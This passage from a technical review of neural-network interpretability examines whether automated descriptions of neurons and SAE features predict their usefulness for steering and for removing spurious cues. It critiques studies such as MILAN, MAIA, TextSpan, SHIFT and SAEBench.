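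The table shows each method's average AUC and two versions of its accuracy score. The last two rows give the rank correlation between accuracy and AUC, which is 1 if the four methods rank in the same order on both, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Accuracy, both classifiers | Accuracy, ResNet-50 only | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, Places365 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
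| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.180 | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.136 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.147 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |
| Rank correlation with accuracy on both classifiers | | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rank correlation with accuracy on ResNet-50 only | | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the task agrees with their accuracy scores. The rank correlations are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, but there are only four methods. If accuracy were unrelated to performance on the task, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur one time in six. The three results also aren't independent, because they all use the same neurons and descriptions. The task used only ResNet-50, and the correlation for Places365 falls to 0.4 when the accuracy scores also come from that classifier alone.

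Some of the differences in AUC are also tiny. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, Linear Explanations scored only 0.001 higher than CLIP-Dissect. INVERT came last on that dataset although its descriptions of ResNet-50 were the second most accurate, perhaps because its labels came from a dataset of mainly objects.

Even with more methods, the task would still closely resemble the accuracy score. Both depend on whether a neuron activates on images that fit a piece of text, so large disagreements would be surprising. The main difference is that the accuracy score averages over random neurons, while the task uses only the best match for each class. A method could therefore describe most neurons badly and still do well on the task if it described the few relevant ones correctly. The experiment also doesn't test how well neurons chosen from labelled images, without any descriptions, would do. It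 shows that descriptions can locate useful neurons, but it provides little evidence on whether higher accuracy would help with a job like debugging.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the accuracy of descriptions with performance on a less similar task, steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE's accuracy by having a language model describe its features and then use the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate the features. They scored steering by amplifying features while the model the SAE was trained on generated text, and having a judge rate whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

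The SAEs with more accurate descriptions tended to have higher steering scores, but the relationship was weak (Kendall's rank correlation 0.298, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher accuracy score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the SAEs with the fewest active features, and there was no clear relationship among those with the most. When Wang and colleagues looked only at features chosen for their large effect on the model's predictions, the overall correlation fell to about zero.

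Wang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than a comparison of four methods. It shows that features that are easy to describe accurately aren't necessarily good for steering. But they varied the SAEs and kept the description method the same, so their result doesn't show whether a better description of the same feature would help someone use it.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

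One likely reason for the weak relationship is that accuracy scores measure how well a description predicts what activates a unit, while steering depends on how the unit affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model produce more text about war. Neither fact alone gives a good description of the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

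They compared the usual exemplar-based descriptions with two kinds based on output:

- VocabProj multiplies the unit's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal state into scores for possible next tokens. A language model then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
- TokenChange amplifies the unit while the model processes random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model writes a description from these tokens.

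Both methods take little compute because they don't require a search through a large collection of text for exemplars. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication per unit.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input-based test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output-based test, they separately amplified the unit and two random units, and let the model continue prompts such as "I think". A judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

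Exemplar-based descriptions did better on the input-based test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output-based test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of information usually gave the best results on both. The main exception was the descriptions that Choi and colleagues wrote for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by generating many candidates and keeping those that predicted activations most accurately. These did best on the input-based test but worse than the output-based descriptions on the output-based test, so they weren't the best guide to what the neurons do.

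Even the best descriptions reached success rates of only 45–50% on the output-based test for units in the layers that contain neurons. The best format also depended on the test. Having one language model write a single description from all the raw information generally worked better for predicting inputs, while joining the separate descriptions worked better for recognizing outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description helps a language model write sentences that activate a unit, while a concise one is easier to match to a text.

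The two kinds of description often agree. The team read both descriptions for 100 SAE features, choosing only features where both had passed both tests. In 41% the descriptions were similar. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the "war" example, and in another 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. So for many features an exemplar-based description would be a fair guide to the output, but a user with only that description wouldn't know which features those were.

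Output-based descriptions can also help with SAE features that seem "dead" because nothing in a large collection of text activates them. In a sample of these features, new prompts written using VocabProj and TokenChange activated 62% of those in the main stream of information between layers, but only 9% of those in the layers that contain neurons. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker followed by one relevant token, so the tokens seem to have mattered more than any polished description of them.

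An accurate description of a neuron could still leave out what someone needs to know. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John". Choi and colleagues, who described it, found that their descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. But those measures cover a neuron's activations, not the words it promotes, so a description of this neuron can get a perfect score without mentioning "John".

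This neuron is polysemantic in its inputs, but its output is much simpler. Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state. This neuron's activation is negative both on prompts about the Gospel and on prompts about the password-cracking program, so it adds the reverse of its vector, which raises the score for "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. An output-based description of this neuron might therefore need only one word.

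## Can descriptions be used to remove spurious features from image classifiers?

If descriptions show which units respond to a spurious feature, researchers can ablate those units and check whether the classifier makes fewer mistakes when the feature is misleading. Three teams have improved a classifier in roughly this way. A fourth found that the units with the most common description in one layer made no difference. In the successful experiments, however, the researchers had a good idea of what the spurious feature was before they started, and methods that use no descriptions have produced comparable gains.

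### Removing neurons that respond to text

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues recreated the problem of the apple labelled "iPod" on a small scale. They took ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of the 1,000 training images in each class. A ResNet18 trained on these images could learn to classify them by the text instead of the object. The test set had 100 images per class, each with a random class name written on it, usually a wrong one.

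The network classified 58.8% of these test images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text. The difference of 11.1 points is roughly what a complete repair would recover. The team's repair had three steps:

1. They described 1,024 neurons with MILAN and kept the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".
2. They ablated each of the 300 separately and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out training images, where any text was correct.
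3. They ablated the 300 cumulatively, starting with the neurons whose loss had mattered least.

Ablating 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, closing 44% of the gap. But the team used those images to decide when to stop, and someone repairing a real classifier might not have any. When the team instead stopped just before accuracy on the held-out training images began to fall without recovering, they ablated only 8 neurons. This raised accuracy on the misleading images by 3.1 points, a net gain of 31 correct answers on a test set of 1,000 images, and closed 28% of the gap.

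As a control, Hernandez and colleagues ignored the descriptions, ranked all the neurons by the same measure of importance and ablated them in that order. Accuracy rose by less than 1 point. The descriptions therefore did help to pick the right neurons, and the improvement from using them didn't come simply from removing neurons that the network could do without.

The ranking may even have made the repair less effective. Half of the held-out images had the correct class name written on them, so a neuron that helped the network read the name would have improved accuracy on those images. Such a neuron would be ranked as important and left until late in the repair, although it might be among the most harmful when the text is wrong.

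Hernandez and colleagues had added the text themselves, so they could have looked for the text neurons by comparing activations with and without it. The control therefore doesn't show that descriptions were necessary. The experiment also can't show which description method is better, because a keyword search can match a crude description as easily as a precise one.

### An agent that tests each neuron

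In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave their agent, MAIA, a less obvious problem using Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated images of four dog breeds. Each breed appears with a particular background in the training images, but the pairings change in the test images. A ResNet-18 trained on this data got 73.1% of the test images right.

The network's final layer has 512 neurons. To reduce the work, the team first used sparse selection to pick the 50 most informative. They did this by fitting a classifier with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. MAIA then ran experiments on each one, typically by generating images of the different breeds in different places. It labelled a neuron "selective" if it responded to only one breed, whatever the background, and "spurious" otherwise. Its instructions were to lean towards "spurious" when unsure. MAIA kept 22 neurons,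 and the team fitted a new final classifier to them.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing neurons. "Biased" images have the misleading link between breed and background, and "balanced" images don't.

| Neurons used | Number | Images used for fitting | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (original network) | 512 | Biased | 73.1% |
| Sparse selection | 50 | Biased | 77.9% |
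| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | Biased | 70.5% |
| Sparse selection | 22 | Biased | 75.7% |
| MAIA's choice from the 50 | 22 | Biased | 83.7% |
| Sparse selection, tuned | 147 | Balanced | 83.0% |
| Sparse selection | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

The neurons MAIA chose did 8 points better than the same number chosen by sparse selection using biased images, so using fewer neurons doesn't explain the gain. But sparse selection did slightly better than MAIA when it used balanced sets of only 320 images each, so a team that can collect a few hundred balanced images has little reason to run 50 investigations with an agent.

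It's also doubtful whether this counts as a use of descriptions. MAIA gave reasons for each verdict, but the repair used only the verdicts. MAIA's instructions didn't specify which breed went with which background, but they listed the five backgrounds (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow) and defined any neuron that depended on something other than a dog as spurious. A short program could generate images of all 20 combinations of the four breeds and five backgrounds, record each neuron's activations and keep the neurons that respond to a single breed on every background. Comparing MAIA with such a program would show whether MAIA's ability to form its own hypotheses helped.

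Generating the missing combinations was probably easier here than it would be for a dataset of real photographs, because Spawrious consists of images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA had version 1.5 of the same model.

### A layer full of "fishing" neurons

Bai and colleagues looked for spurious features that nobody had planted. They applied their method, Describe-and-Dissect, to a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset into ten types of land cover, such as forest, pasture and river. They counted how often each word appeared in the descriptions of neurons in layer 4, the last block before the network's final classifier, and then ablated all the neurons whose descriptions shared a common word.

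The most common description was "fishing", which applied to 41.65% of the layer's neurons. Ablating these neurons left average accuracy at 95.26%, and accuracy on each of the ten classes stayed the same to two decimal places. Ablating the 29.74% described as "pink" or "purple" reduced average accuracy to 24.33%. Accuracy fell to zero on six classes, including forest and residential areas, but only from 95% to 88.33% on annual crops.

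Bai and colleagues conclude that the "fishing" neurons are irrelevant to the task and that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the six classes. The experiment supports the claim about fishing, but not the one about colour. The fall in accuracy shows that the classifier needs the pink and purple neurons, but it could also need them if they responded to a legitimate feature. To show that colour is spurious, Bai and colleagues would need images in which it points to the wrong class, as Hernandez and colleagues had for text.

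The result for "pink" and "purple" also needs a comparison with ablating a random 30% of the layer. Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison in another experiment, with a model called Tile2Vec. They ablated the neurons whose descriptions resembled no other neuron's, which made up 23% to 59% of a layer, and retrained the final classifier. Accuracy was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than after random ablation and close to that of the full network.

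The word "fishing" may not describe anything the neurons do with satellite images. The images used to describe them included everyday photographs from ImageNet, so the neurons may respond to people fishing and stay inactive on fields and forests. Or the neurons may never activate at all. Every image would then tie for the highest activation, and the software might return the same few images for each neuron. If those images came from ImageNet's first class, the tench, a fish that people often photograph in an angler's hands, that could explain hundreds of identical labels. This is a guess that anyone can check by looking at the activations.

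The number of neurons with a given description is a poor guide to how much the feature matters. A person reading the descriptions of layer 4 would naturally have started with "fishing" and wasted their time. Similarly, Hernandez and colleagues took MILAN's 300 text neurons as confirmation that the network devoted substantial capacity to text, but the count alone doesn't show how strongly those neurons affected its answers. Ablating neurons on images from the actual task measures that effect and takes little compute.

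### Removing described attention heads from CLIP

The largest gain from descriptions came from attention heads, components that gather information from different parts of an input. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied versions of CLIP in which the vector for an image is a sum of contributions from the network's layers and heads. They found that the last four attention layers make most of the direct contribution to this sum. In one version, those layers contain 64 heads.

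CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so the team could compare a head's contributions directly with sentences. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a large pool of sentences written by ChatGPT. For *K* images on which a head's outputs are *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, with average *c̄*, it looks for a small set of sentences *T* that makes this quantity large:

*V*(*T*) = the average over the *K* images of ‖Proj_T(*c* − *c̄*)‖²

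Here Proj_T keeps only the part of the output that lies along the directions of the chosen sentences, so *V*(*T*) measures how much of the variation in the head's output they account for. TextSpan picks the sentence that accounts for the most variation, removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining sentences, and repeats. This produces a ranked list of sentences for each head. One list included "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", and the team summarized that head as "geo-locations". Other heads seemed to specialize in colours, shapes, letters or counting.

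They then used these roles on Waterbirds, a standard test for spurious features. Its images show birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, but it also relies on the background. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the heads they associated with the background, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst) rose from 48% to 73%.

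The descriptions mattered more here than in the keyword search for text, because the researchers had to work out from each list what the head was doing. This was practical for 64 heads but wouldn't be for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a language model. As with MILAN, the researchers also had to know that the background was the problem.

A more recent method drops the descriptions from this step. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, object that summarizing the lists takes extensive manual effort and is often inconclusive. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses images in which the bird and the background conflict. It finds the head with the most influence on each prediction, then compares the images CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Heads with more influence when CLIP is wrong probably carry information about the background, and those with more influence when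 it is right probably carry information about the bird. It replaces the output of each background head with its average and uses a list of visual differences between the classes, written by GPT-4o, to strengthen the bird heads.

Yeo and colleagues report an improvement of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other methods that avoid retraining, including TextSpan. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of heads, because Locate-Then-Correct also strengthens the useful ones. Finding the conflicting images requires a background label for each image, or at least CLIP's guess at one, so the user still has to suspect that the background is a spurious feature. The team used interpretation to check the choice of heads rather than to make it, and found that what the chosen heads represented agreed with the selection.

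### Repairs that use no descriptions

Last-layer retraining changes only how much weight each neuron has in the final decision. The user collects a small set of images in which every combination of class and spurious feature is equally common, and fits a new last layer to it. Relying on the spurious feature doesn't help on these images, so the new layer gives it less weight.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50. Accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 72.86% to 92.55%, and overall accuracy rose too. The ResNet-50's initial worst-group accuracy was about the same as CLIP's after Gandelsman and colleagues removed the background heads, but the two methods can't be compared fairly because only the ResNet-50 had been trained on Waterbirds images.

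The results were more mixed on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch attached to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did, so the patch was a reliable but medically meaningless sign that a lesion was harmless. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.29% to 77.72%.

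Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the skin classifier. Retraining had removed the influence of some neurons that responded only to patches, but it had kept others that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. These neurons are also a problem for description-based repairs because, even with a perfect description, ablating such a neuron loses information about the lesion, and keeping it lets the patch affect the diagnosis.

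Some methods don't require anyone to identify the spurious feature. In September 2026, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed that a simple change to the activations can help. They start from the observation that a probe trained on a network's activations tends to prefer features that vary a lot. During training, it usually pays a penalty for large weights:

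penalty = *τ* × the sum over all directions *j* of *v*ⱼ² / *λ*ⱼ

where *τ* sets the strength of the penalty, *v*ⱼ is how much the probe relies on direction *j* after adjusting for scale, and *λ*ⱼ is how much the activations vary in that direction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the background has a variance of 25 and the shape of the bird has a variance of 1. Relying on the background then costs 25 times less than relying equally on the shape. Whitening rescales the activations and removes the correlations between them, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and the background loses this advantage.

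On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with a probe on the raw activations. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the features that vary most are the spurious ones. Negation words may not fit that pattern, and a model might also need them to give the right answer.

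They also tested NeuronTune, which is closer to MILAN's repair because it too removes individual neurons. It removes neurons with high activations on images that the network misclassifies, then fits a new probe to the rest. This requires knowing which images are misclassified, but not labeling the spurious feature. Comparing NeuronTune with a keyword search of the descriptions, with each removing the same number of neurons, would show how much the descriptions add.

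### Finding spurious features by looking at exemplars

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) found previously unknown spurious features by asking people to look at images. They took a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input and picked the five neurons that contributed most to each of 232 ImageNet classes. This gave 1,160 neuron-class pairs. For each pair, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with the relevant regions highlighted. They judged whether the neuron was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background.

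The majority considered 160 of the pairs spurious, including one that linked fingers to the class "band aid". The team then used the neurons to highlight the same features in many more images, and added noise to those regions to measure how much a classifier relied on each feature. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise in the regions of any spurious feature reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in the regions of any genuine feature reduced it by less than 5%.

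In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) went on to remove the spurious features they found. Single neurons often highlight similar groups of images, so they used combinations of neurons. For each class, they found directions that accounted for differences among its training images, and a researcher looked at the images that most activated ten of these directions. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second check, they had 322 spurious directions in 233 classes. For example, classifiers mistook bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus plants for koalas.

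Their repair, SpuFix, reduces a class's score whenever a spurious direction has raised it:

new score = old score − the sum over the spurious directions of max(*α*, 0)

where *α* is a direction's contribution to the score. They tested it on images that contained a spurious feature but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. For the network in which they had found the directions, the average AUC for telling these images from real examples of the class rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The gains on stronger classifiers were much smaller. One of the largest was from 0.882 to 0.907.

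The test favours SpuFix somewhat, because Neuhaus and colleagues found the images by searching a large collection for high values of *α*, the same quantity SpuFix removes. The smaller gains on other classifiers are therefore a better guide to how well it would work elsewhere.

### When a description could help

The methods differ in what the user has to know or provide at the start, and in whether the user learns what the feature is.

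| Method | What the user needs | Does the user learn what the feature is? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search and ablation (MILAN) | The name of the feature | No, the user already knows |
| Testing neurons with an agent (MAIA) | The classes and the settings in which they appear | Possibly, from the agent's reasons |
| Removing described heads (TextSpan) | The name of the feature and time to read the lists | No, the user already knows |
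| Comparing heads on right and wrong answers (Locate-Then-Correct) | Images grouped by class and feature, or a way to guess the groups | No, the user already knows |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set of images balanced by class and feature | No, the user already knows |
| NeuronTune | Labelled images, including some the network gets wrong | No |
| Whitening | Ordinary class labels, and a spurious feature that varies a lot | No |
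| Looking at exemplars (SpuFix) | Someone to inspect images for every class | Yes |

The skin lesion images show how a description could help a team that doesn't yet know what is wrong with its classifier. None of the malignant images had coloured patches, so Le and colleagues had to add patches to some of them before they could balance their data. A team that hadn't noticed the patches wouldn't have known to do this. If a neuron that strongly favoured "benign" were described as, say, "coloured stickers", the description would suggest the problem, and the team could then fix it by adding patches to malignant images and retraining the last layer.

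There is some evidence that descriptions can suggest unexpected errors. Hernandez and colleagues searched automatically for neurons whose descriptions combined very different concepts, and found one whose description mentioned both animals and vehicles. The neuron strongly influenced classes such as "amphibian" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the result as an amphibian. But this is one selected example, and they didn't try to repair the fault.

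People can often find spurious features directly from exemplars, as the work on hummingbirds and freight cars shows, so descriptions have to offer some advantage over five images and 45 seconds of a researcher's time. They might help at scale, because a language model could read the descriptions of every neuron in a network and flag any that seem out of place. They might also help with properties that have no particular location in an image. Singla and Feizi warn that their highlighted regions might not reveal a reliance on gender or race, which a description could mention. But a vague description such as "similar color patterns" could hide a problem that would be obvious from the images.

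Even an accurate description doesn't show whether a feature is spurious, because that depends on the class. Neuhaus and colleagues found that jets of water made classifiers predict "fireboat", even when the image showed a fountain. A neuron described as "jets of water" would be suspicious if it supports "fireboat" but reasonable if it supports "fountain". If the same neuron supports both, ablating it might fix one class and damage the other. SpuFix avoids this by removing the water jet's contribution only from the "fireboat" score. A repair based on descriptions could do the same if it recorded which classes each neuron supports.

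## Can descriptions be used to remove unwanted cues from language models?

The clearest success so far involved a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked at what 67 SAE features responded to, ablated 55 of them, and removed almost all of the classifier's reliance on gender. Unlike last-layer retraining, this required no labelled examples in which gender pointed to the wrong answer. But they read exemplars rather than written descriptions, and they had built the gender cue into the training data themselves. Two of them later helped turn the experiment into a benchmark, which is usually run without anyone reading about the features.

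### How SHIFT works

The task is to tell from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right from the pronouns "he" and "she". They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

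The classifier was a probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model for which the team had trained SAEs. Their repair, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep those above a threshold. This left 67 features.
2. Look at each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
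3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies with those features still ablated.

The estimate in the first step is of a feature's indirect effect. For a feature *a* and a biography *x*, this is

effect = *m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*)

where *m* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A large positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so the team approximated it from gradients.

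In the second step, a researcher looked at the passages from a general collection of text that activated the feature most, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the feature was ablated. For example, the team ablated a feature that was active on words about women in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept one that was active on words about nursing, such as "RN".

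The probe can be retrained on data that still contains the gender cue because ablating the gender features makes the shortcut hard to relearn. The probe then has to make better use of the remaining features.

### What SHIFT achieved

The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column is the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Uses labels from the balanced set? | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
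| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck (20 keywords) | No | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 SAE features | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on the balanced set | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

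With retraining, SHIFT was as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, and only about 3 points less accurate on the worst-performing group. This result is stronger than those from any of the repairs to image classifiers, because nothing in the training data indicated that the classifier should predict profession rather than gender. That information came entirely from the person who judged the features.

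Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with labels. For comparison, the team used the gender labels in the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. They call this a "skyline", meaning a rough upper limit. Ablating these features gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. This may be because some features that help predict gender also help predict profession, and a person would tend to keep those.

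Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Machine-learning researchers rated the SAE features that mattered most to the classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, on average, and the corresponding neurons at 36.0. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to choose which neurons to ablate, accuracy on the worst group was only 41.5%.

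This is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks. The team's "neurons" include individual coordinates of the stream of information between layers, which aren't neurons in the usual sense. The team also looked at positive and negative activations together. One of their uninterpretable examples had positive activations on tokens starting with capital letters and negative ones on many tokens with no obvious theme. Cammarata, whose estimate for neurons is more favourable, treated the two signs separately and used a much larger model. If information about gender is spread over more neurons than SAE features, ablating 55 of each also isn't an equal test.

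### Did anyone need to read the features?

The concept bottleneck in the table is a fairly simple competing method. The team listed 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trained a probe whose only inputs were the similarities between the model's representation of a biography and its representation of each word. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% to 67.7%. Writing such a list takes a few minutes and requires knowing what the classifier should use, but not what it is wrongly using.

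A follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, found that most of SHIFT's benefit came from a small part of the model. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the embedding, the first stage of the model, which represents each token without its context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. This produced over 90% of the worst-group improvement that SHIFT achieved before retraining. Ablating only the later features gave 84% overall but 58.5% on the worst group.

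Features this early in the model can do little more than detect particular words, so the obvious alternative is to delete those words. The post describes removing pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and training a new probe, which was unbiased. Anyone who knew that gender was the problem could therefore have fixed this classifier by editing the text, without an SAE.

Marks and colleagues' main claim is that SHIFT works even if nobody knows what the unwanted cue is. The procedure does allow for this, because in the second step the person only asks whether a feature is relevant to telling professors from nurses. They don't have to name gender, as they would in a keyword search.

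But the researchers who judged the features had chosen the training data to make gender misleading, so the experiment doesn't test whether SHIFT reveals an unknown cue. It shows that people who expect gender features can recognize them. A better test would give the 67 features to someone who knows only the intended task. They would probably notice the gender cue here, because most of the features respond to gendered words. A cue would be harder to notice if it were subtle or accounted for only two or three of the features.

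Judging relevance can also require knowledge that the features don't supply. For example, a feature that responds to mentions of maternity wards is relevant to nursing, but it might also help the classifier guess that someone is a woman. A reader who didn't think of gender would keep the feature, while one who did might ablate it and lose useful information.

The experiment doesn't test written descriptions either, because the researchers worked directly from the exemplars and the affected tokens. This is practical with 67 features, and one-line descriptions might only have hidden details. Descriptions would save more time if the classifier depended on thousands of features. Researchers could use SHIFT's features to test, with little effort, whether people or language models would make the same 55 choices from descriptions alone.

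### How SHIFT became a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT to compare SAEs with one another. They reasoned that an SAE with separate features for gender and profession should make it possible to remove one and keep the other. Their measure, spurious correlation removal (SCR), is

*S* = (*A*_abl − *A*_base) / (*A*_oracle − *A*_base)

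where *A*_base is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data, *A*_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and *A*_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the label that it should predict. A score of 0 means that the ablation achieved nothing, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap.

For the results in the table, the formula gives SHIFT without retraining a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The 55 neurons score 0.44. The 55 SAE features chosen with gender labels also score 0.86, although their worst-group accuracy was much lower than SHIFT's. The formula uses average accuracy, so it leaves out worst-group accuracy, the one respect in which the human judgements were better.

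Karvonen and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the features to ablate. In the version closest to SHIFT, they took the features with the most influence on the biased probe and used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge them. For each feature, the judge was given five exemplars and the five tokens that the feature promoted most. It summarized the feature in one sentence, then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept. The team ablated the features judged unrelated to the intended label.

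The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers'. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after the team had adjusted the instructions to improve agreement. The judge tended to miss connections. It wrote short descriptions but could also see the exemplars when it gave its ratings, so the test doesn't show how well the descriptions would have worked alone.

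The other version uses no judge. The team trained a second probe to predict the unwanted label, such as gender, and ranked the features by how much they contributed to it:

influence of feature *a* = (**d**ₐ · **P**) × (average activation with the concept − average activation without it)

Here **d**ₐ is the direction that the feature adds to the model's activations, and **P** is the direction that the probe reads. A feature ranks high if it points the same way as the probe and is more active on, say, women's biographies than on men's.

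Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests applied to more than 200 SAEs, therefore used only the probe to choose features, to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language model. The paper reports that people and a language model had both found the chosen features interpretable and relevant. Its cue-removal tests cover four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious cue, and four pairs of product categories, with the reviewer's opinion as the cue. The main results come from ablating 20 features.

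This is reasonable if the aim is to compare SAEs. But taking the judge out changes what the test is about in three ways.

- The probe needs examples labelled with the unwanted cue. SHIFT was interesting because it didn't. With such labels, a user could turn to established methods of erasing a known concept from a model's activations, and Karvonen and colleagues state that they weren't trying to improve on those.
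- The test no longer checks that the features mean anything. On a closely related measure, which tests whether ablating the features for one class leaves probes for other classes intact, an SAE with random weights scored fairly well when there was no judge.
- Two description methods would always get the same score, because no descriptions are involved.

The benchmark also became a less realistic test of repairing a classifier. In Pythia-70M, the biased probe relied mostly on gender. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, it relied mostly on profession, and with some training settings it hardly used gender at all. The team changed the settings so that the probe would pick up both, then ablated features related to profession and measured how well the probe could predict gender. For professors and nurses, its accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83%, while its accuracy on profession fell from 86% to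 65%. This is a valid test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but probably no one would want the resulting classifier.

### What the benchmark found, and whether to trust it

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that increasing the number of features in an SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally made descriptions of the features more accurate, but for most types of SAE it made the removal of spurious cues worse. They suggest that in a larger SAE, a concept such as gender splits into several narrower features. Each may be easy to describe, but someone who wants to remove gender has to find all of them. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with size.

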